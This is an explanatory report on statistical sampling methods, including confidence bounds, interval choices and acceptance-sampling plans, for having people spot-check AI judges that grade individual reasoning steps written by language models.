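# Statistical sampling designs for human spot-checks of AI grading of reasoning steps

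## What a human spot-check of step grades measures

Step grading means judging a written chain of reasoning one step at a time, whereas ordinary grading covers only the final answer. The reasoning usually comes from a language model, the solver, which writes its solution in separate steps. A second AI system, the judge, accepts or rejects each step. Some judges are process reward models, which developers train specifically to score steps. Others are general language models working from a prompt. Developers use the grades to train solvers, choose among several solutions and filter training data.

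A human spot-check audits the AI judge that grades reasoning steps. A person grades a small random sample of the steps the judge graded, and the auditor compares the two sets of grades. Statistical methods then turn that comparison into an upper limit on the judge's error rate over all the steps, most of which no person has read. The methods come from survey sampling, financial auditing and factory inspection, and most are older than language models.

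### Why developers grade steps, and why a machine does most of it

When a ten-step solution ends in a wrong answer, a reward based on the answer penalises all ten steps, although nine may be sound. When the answer is right, the same reward credits every step, including false ones. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether judges notice when a derivation does not fit its answer, criticises answer-only checkers for passing such lucky guesses. Answer-based rewards are also hard to apply to proofs, which often have no short answer to compare with a key. According to *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026), Uesato and colleagues compared rewards for steps with rewards for answers in 2022, and Lightman and colleagues established the modern process reward model in 2023 with PRM800K, a large set of step labels.

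A solution with a correct final answer can still contain a flawed step. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts with doctoral-level mathematics look for the earliest error in solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, they found errors in 3.5% on GSM8K (grade-school problems), 18.8% on MATH (competition problems), 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH (both largely Olympiad-level). These rates describe 2024 models and a selected set of solutions, because the team discarded about 30% of solutions when annotators could not agree.

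Newer models still reach correct answers through solutions that contain false steps. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (15.6%) contained a false step, but in only two was the error in the argument that supported the conclusion. These figures can't be compared with ProcessBench's to show a trend, because the subject and labelling rules differ. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) likewise found that errors in steps seldom affect the final answer, so checking answers will not reveal them.

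Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Hard2Verify*, a benchmark of step grading on Olympiad-level mathematics, that step rewards had brought only limited gains over answer rewards in training. They attribute this to process reward models measuring whether a step could lead to a correct answer, not whether the step is correct. Math-Shepherd, for example, a method for labelling steps without people, estimates the probability of reaching a correct final answer from a given step. Zheng and colleagues object that such labels depend on the model that wrote the solutions and become unreliable where right answers often follow from wrong steps.

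Human labels avoid that problem but take a lot of expert time. Hard2Verify's experts took an average of 90 minutes to grade a solution and another 63 to review it. At that pace, the first grading of 20,000 solutions would take 30,000 hours. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a cost of about 40 cents per solution for Claude Opus 4.6 to judge the same benchmark, and about 3 cents for a panel of three copies of a cheaper open-weight model. For 20,000 solutions, that would be roughly $7,900 with Opus or $650 with the panel. Even a small set of problems can produce many steps. In another experiment by the same team, 64 attempts at each of 30 competition problems produced 295,453 steps.

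### One judge, several error rates

In an invented case, a solver has written 20,000 solutions of 10 steps each, and a judge has graded all 200,000 steps, accepting 180,000 and rejecting 20,000. The auditor knows those two totals but not how many steps are sound and how many are flawed, and can use up to 600 human checks to find out. The true division is as follows.

| | Sound steps | Flawed steps | Total |
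|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 178,200 | 1,800 | 180,000 |
| Judge rejects | 2,000 | 18,000 | 20,000 |
| Total | 180,200 | 19,800 | 200,000 |

The 1,800 flawed steps that the judge accepted are false acceptances, and the 2,000 sound steps it rejected are false rejections. Together they are 3,800 wrong grades, an overall error rate of 1.9%. The false-acceptance share is the fraction of accepted steps that are flawed, which is 1,800 of 180,000, or 1%. The miss rate is the fraction of flawed steps that the judge accepts, which is 1,800 of 19,800, or 9.1%.

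The last two figures count the same 1,800 mistakes and differ only in what they divide by. The false-acceptance share starts from the judge's verdict and asks how far to trust an acceptance. The miss rate starts from the truth and asks how good the judge is at catching flaws. If *p* is the fraction of all steps that are flawed, *m* the miss rate and *r* the fraction of sound steps that the judge rejects, then

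false-acceptance share = *pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)).

Here *p* is 9.9%, *m* is 9.1% and *r* is 1.1%, which gives a false-acceptance share of 1%. When flawed steps are rare, the low *p* lowers this share however poor the judge is. A judge that accepted every step would be right on 90.1% of this population and have a false-acceptance share of 9.9%, even though its miss rate would be 100%. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite case in research mathematics, where valid solutions are rare and a checker that rejects everything has high accuracy.

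Papers name these rates inconsistently, so a reader has to check the denominator. *VeryTrace* (2026) reports a "false accept rate" of 9.7% for its checker on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench. This is a miss rate, the share of flawed solutions that the checker accepted, because the same evaluation gives an error-detection recall of 90.3%. The false-acceptance share, which is the share of accepted solutions that are flawed, is 10.5%, based on the reported acceptance precision of 0.895. The two numbers are close because about half of the solutions in that test contain an error. If only 9.9% of solutions were flawed, and the miss rate and the reported false-rejection rate of 11.4% stayed the same, the false-acceptance share would be about 1.2%.

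The rate to audit depends on how the developer uses the grades. If accepted steps earn reward or go into a training set, the false-acceptance share measures how much of that material is flawed, and reviewers can estimate it by checking only accepted steps. If the developer uses the judge to detect flawed steps, the miss rate matters. Estimating it requires checking rejected steps too, because its denominator includes the flawed steps that the judge caught.

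### How many flawed steps judges miss

Hard2Verify gives the most direct evidence on miss rates because its annotators labelled every step, not just the first error. Pandit and colleagues took 80 recent problems from ten competition sources, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, and collected 200 solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours grading all 1,860 steps, and marked 1,080 correct and 780 incorrect.

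The team tested 29 judges in October 2025. The weaker ones erred mostly by accepting incorrect steps, because they marked nearly every step as correct. In one case, the solver showed that an equality held at a single point and then treated it as an identity between polynomials. The annotators rejected the step, but the judge, a 36-billion-parameter open-weight model, accepted it without mentioning the gap.

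| Judge | Date and source | Sound steps accepted | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | October 2025, Pandit and colleagues | 94.4% | 21.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | October 2025, Pandit and colleagues | 97.5% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | October 2025, Pandit and colleagues | 89.5% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | October 2025, Pandit and colleagues | 98.2% | 85.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | October 2025, Pandit and colleagues | 98.4% | 89.9% |
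| GPT-5.4 | August 2026, Wang and colleagues | 85.0% | 17.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2026, Wang and colleagues | 89.9% | 37.5% |
| Panel of five models | August 2026, Wang and colleagues | 81.9% | 12.9% |

For the 2026 rows, the share of sound steps accepted is calculated from the balanced accuracy that Wang and colleagues report, which is the mean of the accuracies on sound and flawed steps. Their prompt differs from the original one, so small differences between the years mean little. With the original prompt, GPT-5.4 scored about the same as GPT-5 had (85.3 against 85.8 on a combined measure of both accuracies). Extra runs help more than the newer model did. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (May 2026) ran the small model GPT-5.4 mini eight times on each solution and counted a step as flawed if any run flagged it. This caught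 around 90% of the flawed steps but raised more false alarms.

A poor detector can look accurate when few steps are flawed. GPT-4.1 misses 86% of the flawed steps in Hard2Verify, where 42% of steps are flawed. Its error rates there imply an accuracy of 63%, and 39% of the steps it accepts are flawed. With the same error rates in the running example, where 9.9% of steps are flawed, its accuracy would be 90%, and 8.8% of the steps it accepts would be flawed. Miss rates would also change with the difficulty of the problems, so a benchmark figure cannot replace an audit of the grades a developer actually uses.

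Recent judges do better on easier material. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 graded 200 ProcessBench solutions from the GSM8K and MATH subsets. It named the exact first error in 85 of 100 flawed solutions and passed 97 of 100 clean ones. However, it had the reference solution, and such help may not improve detection of every kind of error. Yeadon and colleagues found that giving judges the correct final answer greatly improved detection on solutions with a wrong answer. They found no evidence of improvement on the 24 solutions that had a right answer but contained a false step, which are the cases developers originally wanted step grades for.

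### "Is this step correct?" and "do you endorse this way of reasoning?"

An audit counts disagreements between the judge and a person, so what it measures depends on the question the person is asked. Even if the question is only whether a step is correct, annotators need a rule for steps that build on an earlier error. Suppose step 4 of a solution computes *x* = 2 where the true value is 3, and steps 5 to 10 follow by valid algebra from the wrong value. Hard2Verify's annotators reject any step that rests on an earlier mistake, so they would count seven flawed steps. If annotators instead judged only whether each step follows from the one before, they would count one. A judge that rejects step 4 and accepts the rest has made six false acceptances under the first rule and none under the second. ProcessBench avoids this ambiguity by asking only for the earliest error.

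Grading rules also differ on how to treat gaps in justification. Hard2Verify gives no credit for a conclusion without sufficient support, whereas Yeadon and colleagues do not label a plausible claim false merely because its justification is incomplete. Some benchmarks grade steps on more than whether they are true. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) describes PRMBench as treating redundant steps as a kind of error.

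Whether a person endorses the way of reasoning is a separate question. A judge prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) comes close to it by telling the judge to pass a proof if "a reasonable mathematician would accept it", even if it has small gaps. The labelling scheme in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) goes further, with separate labels for shortcuts, lucky guesses and reasoning that appears to have been made up after the answer.

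A step's correctness and a checker's endorsement can differ in either direction. A solver may state its answer first and then assemble true steps that played no part in finding it. A checker could mark each step correct and still not want training to reward the method. A solver may also make a false claim while trying an idea, notice the problem and backtrack. Eight of the 24 hidden errors that Yeadon and colleagues found were in exploratory branches or had been repaired before the conclusion. A checker might well endorse the reasoning around such an error.

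The choice between asking checkers whether a step is correct and asking whether they endorse it can change the result more than any refinement of the statistics. Suppose checkers would find 1% of the accepted steps incorrect but would decline to endorse 5%. An audit of endorsement would then put the total at 9,000 steps instead of 1,800. If the judge was told to grade only correctness, most of those 9,000 reflect disagreement about the standard, not mistakes in applying it. The auditor can prevent this confusion by giving the judge and the checkers the same written rule, and by recording endorsement as a second answer with its own error count. In the running example, a flawed step is one that is incorrect under such a shared rule.

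Recording the judge's reasons may also be useful, because comparing verdicts alone counts a judge as correct even when it rejects a flawed step for the wrong reason. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), which tests judges on whole proofs, the average share of invalid proofs caught fell by 12.3 points when a catch counted only if the judge also explained and located the error correctly.

### From 600 checks to an upper bound

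After defining the error, the auditor has to specify the population, which is the set of grades the claim covers. For the false-acceptance share in the running example, the population is the 180,000 accepted steps. The sampling frame is the list the auditor draws from, and it can be narrower than the population. Pandit and colleagues removed degenerate outputs and solutions that packed their content into a few long steps, which is reasonable for a benchmark. If an auditor filtered a training log the same way, the audit would cover only the solutions that remained.

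The auditor uses a random number generator to pick grades from the frame, and every grade has a known, nonzero chance of selection. A checker who hunts for suspicious steps may well find more errors per hour, but the auditor can't use those errors to calculate anything about the steps left unread. The audit rate is the probability that a given grade goes to a human checker. With all 600 checks on the 180,000 accepted steps, the rate for those steps is 1 in 300, or about 0.33%. If the checks were spread evenly over all 200,000 grades, it would be 0.3%.

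If 1% of accepted steps are flawed, a draw of 600 will contain 6 flawed steps on average, but one draw may contain 2 and another 11. The observed fraction can fall well below the true rate by luck. An upper confidence bound allows for this because it is calculated to fall below the true error rate in at most a stated share of repeated audits, commonly 5%. This guarantee applies to the method over many possible draws, and it assumes the human verdicts are correct.

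If an auditor finds 6 flawed steps in a sample of 600, the estimated share of flawed steps is 1%. A standard exact method puts the 95% upper bound at just under 2%, or about 3,500 of the 180,000 steps. If the true share is 1%, this method sets the bound too low only when the sample contains one flawed step or none. This happens in about 1.7% of audits, within the 5% the method allows.

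## How many checks are needed to bound an error rate

The bound of just under 2% for 6 flawed steps in 600 comes from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of errors in a random sample. The reasoning is easiest to follow when the checkers find no errors.

### Samples with few errors or none

If a fraction *p* of accepted steps is flawed, one random step is sound with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* random steps are all sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a true rate of 1%, 100 checks would turn up no flaw 37% of the time, so a clean sample of 100 is weak evidence against that rate. A clean sample of 299 is much stronger, because it would occur less than 5% of the time. The auditor therefore chooses α, the largest acceptable chance of a wrong claim, and takes enough checks that

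(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ α, or *n* ≥ ln α / ln(1 − *p*).

The inequality changes direction because ln(1 − *p*) is negative. With α = 0.05 and *p* = 0.01, the right-hand side is −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, which rounds up to 299 checks.

The logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*. A clean sample of *n* checks therefore puts the 95% upper bound at about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had seen no complications in a series of more than 30 patients. In the running example, 600 clean checks would give a bound of 0.5% (0.498% exactly), or 900 of the 180,000 accepted steps. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and a 1% bound takes 459 clean checks.

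The bound is an upper limit on the error rate, not an estimate of it. A judge with no errors in 300 checks has a bound of 1%, and one with no errors in 3,000 has a bound of 0.1%, but the tenfold difference comes only from the number of checks. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds in later calculations to be conservative can backfire.

If the checkers find *c* errors, the same argument applies to the probability of finding *c* or fewer:

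Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ ≤ α, with the sum running from *k* = 0 to *c*.

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Solving for the smallest *n* gives the number of checks needed to support each bound with 95% confidence.

| Upper bound on the error rate | No errors found | One error found | Two errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
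| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

A bound ten times tighter requires about ten times as many checks, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 would require nearly 30,000 checks that find no errors. These figures apply when the auditor draws steps individually from the whole list. Drawing whole solutions and checking all their steps usually gives less precision for the same number of checks.

The auditor also has to fix the sample size before seeing any results. Suppose an auditor plans 299 checks but extends the sample to 473 whenever the first 299 contain exactly one flaw, to use the next column. If the true error rate is exactly 1%, this auditor will wrongly claim a lower rate in 7.6% of audits instead of 5%.

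A good judge can easily fail a test that requires a sample with no errors. With a true error rate of 0.5%, 299 checks find no errors only 22% of the time, and even with a true rate of 0.1% they do so only 74% of the time. Accept-or-reject plans for whole batches address this by allowing a set number of errors. In the running example, where the true false-acceptance share is 1%, 600 checks have a 61% chance of giving an upper bound below 2%.

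### Clopper–Pearson, Wilson and Wald

Clopper and Pearson published the general form of this calculation in 1934. After *k* errors in *n* checks, their upper limit is the error rate *p* at which the probability of seeing *k* or fewer errors is α. Statistical software computes it as the 1 − α quantile of a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*. The method uses exact binomial probabilities, so its guarantee holds whatever the true error rate is.

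Software usually reports a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of missing the true error rate on each side. An auditor who needs only an upper bound can put the whole 5% on that side, provided the audit plan says so in advance. With no errors in 600 checks, this lowers the upper bound from 0.61% to 0.50%.

The Wald interval, the usual one in introductory textbooks, replaces the binomial distribution with a normal curve. Its upper limit is

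*p̂* + *z* √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*),

where *p̂* is the observed error rate and *z* is 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound or 1.96 for a two-sided interval. The trouble is that *p̂* determines both the centre of the interval and its width. A sample that happens to contain few errors gives an estimate that is too low and also a margin that is too narrow. With no errors the margin is zero, and the formula puts the upper bound at 0%.

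Wilson's interval, from 1927, also uses the normal curve but calculates the margin from each candidate value of the true rate instead of from *p̂*. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives the upper limit

(*k* + *z*²/2 + *z* √(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + *z*²/4)) / (*n* + *z*²).

For 600 checks, the one-sided 95% upper bounds are as follows.

| Errors found in 600 checks | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
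|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.45% | 0.50% |
| 1 | 0.44% | 0.74% | 0.79% |
| 3 | 0.97% | 1.24% | 1.29% |
| 6 | 1.67% | 1.92% | 1.96% |

When the true error rate is 1%, the Wald bound is too low whenever the checkers find three errors or fewer. This happens in 15% of audits, three times the stated risk. The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson bounds are too low in 1.7% of audits.

Adding checks does not reliably make the Wald interval more accurate. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the two-sided 95% Wald interval contains a true rate of 0.5%. The share rises to 94.5% at 591 checks, then drops to 79.2% at 592. It drops because about 15% of audits find exactly one error, and the interval from such an audit ends just above 0.5% at 591 checks but just below it at 592. Their results also undermine the common advice to use the Wald interval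 once the expected number of errors reaches 5 or 10.

Wilson's method is much better but does not guarantee its nominal coverage. After a clean sample of 600, its bound is 0.45%. If the true rate is slightly higher than that, 6.7% of audits will produce a clean sample and so a bound that is too low. Brown and colleagues describe a larger drop in coverage for the two-sided interval, which contains the true rate only about 84% of the time when that rate is close to 0.18/*n*. This drop occurs because the lower limit is too high, so it does not affect an auditor who reports only an upper bound.

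### Advice for language-model evaluations

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) also advise against the Wald interval in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions, drawing the language model's true accuracy uniformly from 0 to 100%. At 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. This average includes many mid-range accuracies, so it understates the problem for an auditor dealing with error rates near 1%. On a real benchmark of 20 questions, some Wald intervals had zero width and others extended below 0 or above 100%.

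Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, reached similar conclusions for text classifiers. With fewer than 50 cases and high accuracy, the Wald interval often contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and sometimes 60% or less. The basic bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, also performed poorly in both papers. It doesn't help after an audit that finds no errors, because every resample will also contain no errors. Anglin's remedy is to add one artificial success and one artificial failure before resampling.

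The papers disagree about Clopper–Pearson. Anglin considers it reasonable, along with Wilson and the Agresti–Coull interval, which applies the Wald formula after adding about two successes and two failures. Bowyer and colleagues consider it too conservative and recommend either Wilson or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all error rates as equally likely. Brown and colleagues call Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative" unless the user insists on guaranteed coverage.

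An audit that promises an upper bound on the error rate needs guaranteed coverage. The Clopper–Pearson bound provides it and is only slightly higher here than the Bayesian bound that Bowyer and colleagues suggest. Their bound equals the Clopper–Pearson bound for the same number of errors and one extra error-free check, so after 600 error-free checks the Bayesian bound is 0.497% and the Clopper–Pearson bound is 0.498%. Brown and colleagues also use the Clopper–Pearson limit for error-free samples in their modified Jeffreys interval, another Bayesian interval, because the unmodified upper limit is too low for those samples. Clopper–Pearson is therefore the sensible default for an upper bound, while Wilson works well for a two-sided interval.

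### Two errors in 100: a published audit

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, report an audit that can serve as a worked example. They trained AI agents to write programs that reproduce the behaviour of scientific software, and built an automatic verifier to decide whether each program's output matches the original. The verifier compares outputs rather than grading reasoning, but the same statistics apply. Two annotators reviewed 200 cases without seeing the verifier's decisions. After settling their disagreements, they judged 100 cases valid and 100 invalid.

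The verifier accepted 2 of the invalid cases and rejected 2 of the valid ones. The paper reports a false-acceptance rate and a false-rejection rate of 2.0% each. This report calls the false-acceptance rate a miss rate.

Each figure is based on two errors in 100 cases, for which the exact two-sided 95% interval is 0.24% to 7.04%, so the verifier might miss as few as 1 invalid case in 400 or as many as 1 in 14. The one-sided 95% upper bound is 6.2%, about three times the reported rate. The Wilson interval is 0.55% to 7.00%. The Wald interval is −0.7% to 4.7%, which includes impossible negative rates and has an upper limit well below the exact one.

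These intervals account only for random sampling error, and the team did not choose its cases purely at random. It took two tasks from each of 46 software families, added eight tasks it considered high-risk, and used one valid and one invalid case from each task. This covers a wide range of software, but the resulting rate applies to this mixture of tasks and not necessarily to the full collection. The team also chose the even split between valid and invalid cases, so the audit does not measure what share of accepted outputs would be invalid in normal use.

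In a larger automated test, Li and colleagues used Wilson intervals for groups without errors, where a Wald interval would have zero width. The verifier made no mistakes on 376 valid structured outputs, and the paper gives the interval for correct decisions as 98.99% to 100%.

### Why the percentage audited matters so little

The binomial distribution treats every draw as independent, as if the auditor could pick the same step twice. In practice, an auditor draws distinct steps from a finite batch, and the exact distribution is the hypergeometric. If a batch of *N* grades contains *D* errors, the probability that a sample of *n* contains *k* of them is

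C(*D*, *k*) C(*N* − *D*, *n* − *k*) / C(*N*, *n*).

The upper bound is the largest *D* for which the probability of seeing *k* or fewer errors exceeds 5%. The following bounds apply when the sample contains no errors.

| Grades in the batch | Checks | Percentage audited | Upper bound on the rate | Upper bound on the number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 600 | 3% | 0.490% | 98 |
| 2,000,000 | 600 | 0.03% | 0.498% | 9,959 |
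| 2,000,000 | 60,000 | 3% | 0.005% | 98 |

A sample of 600 checks gives almost the same bound on the error rate for a batch of 2,000,000 grades as for a batch of 20,000, even though it covers only 0.03% of the larger batch and 3% of the smaller one. Checking 3% of the larger batch would take 60,000 checks and give a far tighter bound than most audits need. Auditors who follow a rule such as "check 3% of all grades" therefore check too few grades in small batches and more than they need in large ones.

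The percentage audited does determine the bound on the number of errors. If the number of errors *D* is small compared with the batch size *N*, a sample of *n* grades misses every error with probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*)ᴰ, so the sample size matters only as a fraction of the batch. If an audit of 3% of either batch finds no errors, the upper bound is therefore 98 errors. This bound is important when the harm comes from each individual error and not from the average quality of the grades.

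Sampling from a finite batch multiplies the standard error of an estimated rate by √((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)), the finite-population correction. The factor is 0.985 for 600 checks out of 20,000 and 0.9998 for 600 out of 2,000,000. It matters only when people check a large part of the batch. With 600 clean checks out of 1,000, for example, at most 3 errors could remain at 95% confidence, a rate of 0.3%, whereas the binomial formula would give 0.5%. Leaving out the correction makes an upper bound slightly too high, which is the safe direction. The correction does not apply if the claim concerns the judge's performance on similar future steps, because the current batch is then itself only a sample.

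### Estimating a rate, bounding it, or comparing two judges

Estimating an error rate *p* to within a margin *d* takes roughly *z*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² checks. A rate near 1% and a margin of half a percentage point require about 1,500 checks at 95% confidence. Halving the margin quadruples the number. For a classifier that is right 90% of the time, Anglin calculates that the Agresti–Coull interval requires 145 cases for a margin of 5 points and 562 for a margin of 2.5 points.

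Some published formulas for human checks estimate other quantities and do not put an upper bound on the share of accepted steps that are flawed. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) calculates how many human ratings a study needs to estimate the average human rating when an AI judge has rated every item. If the judge's ratings explain 70% of the variance in human ratings, 65 human ratings and 2,000 AI ratings give the same precision as 200 human ratings alone. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* (Unell, Dullerud and colleagues) limits the number of annotations needed to measure agreement between people and a judge.

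The number of checks needed to show that an error rate is below a target depends on the gap between the target and the true rate. If the true rate is 1% and the target is 2%, about 900 checks give an 80% chance of success, compared with 61% for the 600 in the running example. If the target is 1.1%, the auditor will need tens of thousands of checks. A developer who can choose the target should therefore set it well above the rate expected from a pilot study.

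Comparing two judges can require many more checks. Suppose a second judge has an overall error rate of 2.9% on the 200,000 steps, against 1.9% for the first. With a separate random sample for each judge, the auditor needs about 3,700 checks per judge for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Far fewer checks are needed if both judges have graded the same steps. Where their verdicts agree, both are right or both are wrong, so those steps cannot contribute to the difference between their error rates. People need to check only a random sample of the disagreements, which a computer can list. Suppose the judges disagree on 6,000 steps and the first judge is right on 4,000 of them. About 70 checks then give roughly the same 80% chance of showing which judge is better, but they leave both error rates unknown. Bowyer and colleagues likewise recommend a paired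 analysis when two models have answered the same questions, because the difficulty of the questions affects both and largely cancels out.

### Why the miss rate costs more

Every check of an accepted step helps to measure the false-acceptance share, but only flawed steps help to measure the miss rate, and the checkers have to find them first. If the auditor spreads 600 checks at random over all 200,000 grades in the running example, about 59 will fall on flawed steps, and the judge will have accepted about 5 of those. The estimated miss rate is then 5/59, or 8.5%, with a 95% upper bound of 17%.

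The number of checks needed is therefore the required number of flawed steps divided by the fraction of steps that are flawed. In Anglin's example, a classifier finds 90% of positive cases. Estimating that rate to within 5 percentage points at 90% confidence takes 99 positive cases, or 396 texts if a quarter of the texts are positive. In the running example, 9.9% of steps are flawed, so finding 99 flawed steps takes about 1,000 checks. Showing that a judge misses fewer than 1% of flawed steps would take at least 299 flawed steps, all caught by the judge, or about 3,000 checks. Sampling accepted and rejected steps separately can reduce the number of checks, but flawed steps remain scarce among the accepted ones.

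Some developers plant errors instead of searching for them. Li and colleagues created most of their invalid cases by altering correct outputs. During development, their verifier accepted none of 28,808 such cases. The rule of three would put its miss rate below about 0.01%, but the team had used these cases to tune the verifier. After the team froze the verifier and planted new kinds of error, human review found 2 misses in 100 invalid cases. Even the lower end of the exact interval for that rate, 0.24%, is more than 20 times the earlier bound. A miss rate measured on planted errors applies to the kinds of error planted, and solvers may make other kinds.

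## Accepting or rejecting whole batches of grades

A confidence bound limits how high the judge's error rate might be, but the developer still has to decide whether to use the grades. With acceptance sampling, the developer makes that decision by a rule fixed in advance. The auditor checks *n* random items from a batch and accepts the whole batch if at most *c* of them are bad. Statisticians write this plan as (*n*, *c*).

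The method comes from the Bell telephone system, where inspectors had to judge large deliveries of parts. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, Dodge and Romig (1929) used probability theory to protect the buyer from bad lots at the lowest inspection cost. They published ready-made plans in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941). The Second World War required assuring lot quality on a much larger scale, and *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982) credits Bell Laboratories staff with much of the early work on the military plans.

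In the running example, the batch is the 180,000 accepted steps that a developer is about to use as reward for training a solver, and a bad item is a false acceptance. If the batch fails, the developer can withhold it from training or have every step regraded. Dodge and Romig's "consumer" can be the next department in the same factory, so here the consumer is the team that trains the solver and the producer is the team that runs the judge. Girshick's *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production* (1948) describes an early clerical application, a plan the US Census Bureau used to control errors in coding and card punching.

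### The operating characteristic curve

An auditor can work out how a plan will perform before checking anything. If a fraction *p* of a large batch is bad, the plan accepts the batch with probability

*P*(*p*) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with the sum running from *k* = 0 to *c*.

The Clopper–Pearson bound uses the same sum, but here the auditor holds *n* and *c* fixed and lets *p* vary. The graph of *P* against *p* is the plan's operating characteristic curve. With (628, 2) and a true rate of 0.1%, the chances of finding no errors, one error and two errors are 53.3%, 33.5% and 10.5%, so the auditor accepts the batch 97.4% of the time.

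| True false-acceptance share | (299, 0) accepts | (628, 2) accepts | (600, 6) accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 39% | 97% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 61% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 4% |

The plans (299, 0) and (628, 2) both reject a batch with 1% false acceptances about 95% of the time. When batches are good, with a true rate of 0.1%, (299, 0) still rejects about one in four, while (628, 2) rejects about one in 38. The extra 329 checks don't help the team that trains on the grades, but they spare the team that runs the judge many false alarms.

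Either plan would almost certainly reject the batch in the running example. A developer who can tolerate any error rate below 2% could use the 600 checks for a (600, 6) plan instead.

### Choosing a plan from two risks

The lot tolerance is an error rate so high that a plan should rarely accept a batch with it, and the consumer's risk is the chance that the plan does. The acceptable quality limit (AQL) is an error rate low enough that the plan should nearly always accept the batch, and the producer's risk is the chance that it rejects a batch at that rate. Dodge and Romig instead calculated the producer's risk at the error rate normally expected from the process. With a lot tolerance of 1% and an AQL of 0.1%, the plans (299, 0) and (628, 2) both have a consumer's risk of 5%, but the producer's risk is 26% for (299, 0) and 3% for (628, 2).

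These requirements give two inequalities in *n* and *c*. They have no direct solution, as NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* explains, so software searches for one. Suppose the AQL is 0.1%, the lot tolerance is 1%, and both risks may be at most 5%. With 0, 1 or 2 errors allowed, limiting the consumer's risk takes at least 299, 473 or 628 checks, the same as for a 1% upper bound. Limiting the producer's risk allows at most 51, about 355 or about 818 checks, because a longer sample would too often turn up more errors than the plan permits. The smallest plan that meets both limits is therefore 628 checks with 2 errors allowed. Raising the AQL to 0.5%, closer to the lot tolerance, would require about 3,100 checks, with 22 errors allowed.

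The chance that an accepted batch is bad depends on how many bad batches arrive, as well as on the consumer's risk. The two are easy to confuse, and Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) come close to doing so in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* when they use the consumer's risk to describe the error rate of a batch that has already passed. Suppose each batch has an error rate of either 0.1% or 1%, and the auditor uses (299, 0). If one incoming batch in ten has the higher rate, 0.7% of accepted batches will have it too. That share rises to 6% if half of incoming batches have the higher rate, and to 100% if all of them do.

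Public health workers use small plans of this kind, which they call lot quality assurance sampling. In 1996 the World Health Organization recommended the method for surveys of childhood immunisation. Each area counts as a lot, and a small sample from it shows whether coverage is likely to be below a set level, without estimating the coverage precisely. An auditor could treat each mathematical topic as a lot. For example, the auditor might check 100 accepted steps in each of six topics and flag any topic with three or more errors. This rule would catch a topic with 5% false acceptances 88% of the time and wrongly flag a topic with 1% about 8% of the time. If all six topics had a rate of 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 39%.

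### Regrading rejected batches

In Dodge and Romig's procedure, called rectifying inspection, inspectors examined every remaining piece in a rejected lot and corrected or replaced the defective ones. Because of this extra work, the plan with the smallest sample may not require the least inspection overall. In one of their examples, a lot has 1,000 pieces, the lot tolerance is 3%, the consumer's risk is 10% and the normal defect rate is 0.45%. The plan with the smallest sample tests 75 pieces and allows no defects, but it rejects so many good lots that inspectors examine 340 pieces per lot on average. Testing 170 pieces and allowing up to two defects reduces that average to 205, the lowest of any of the plans.

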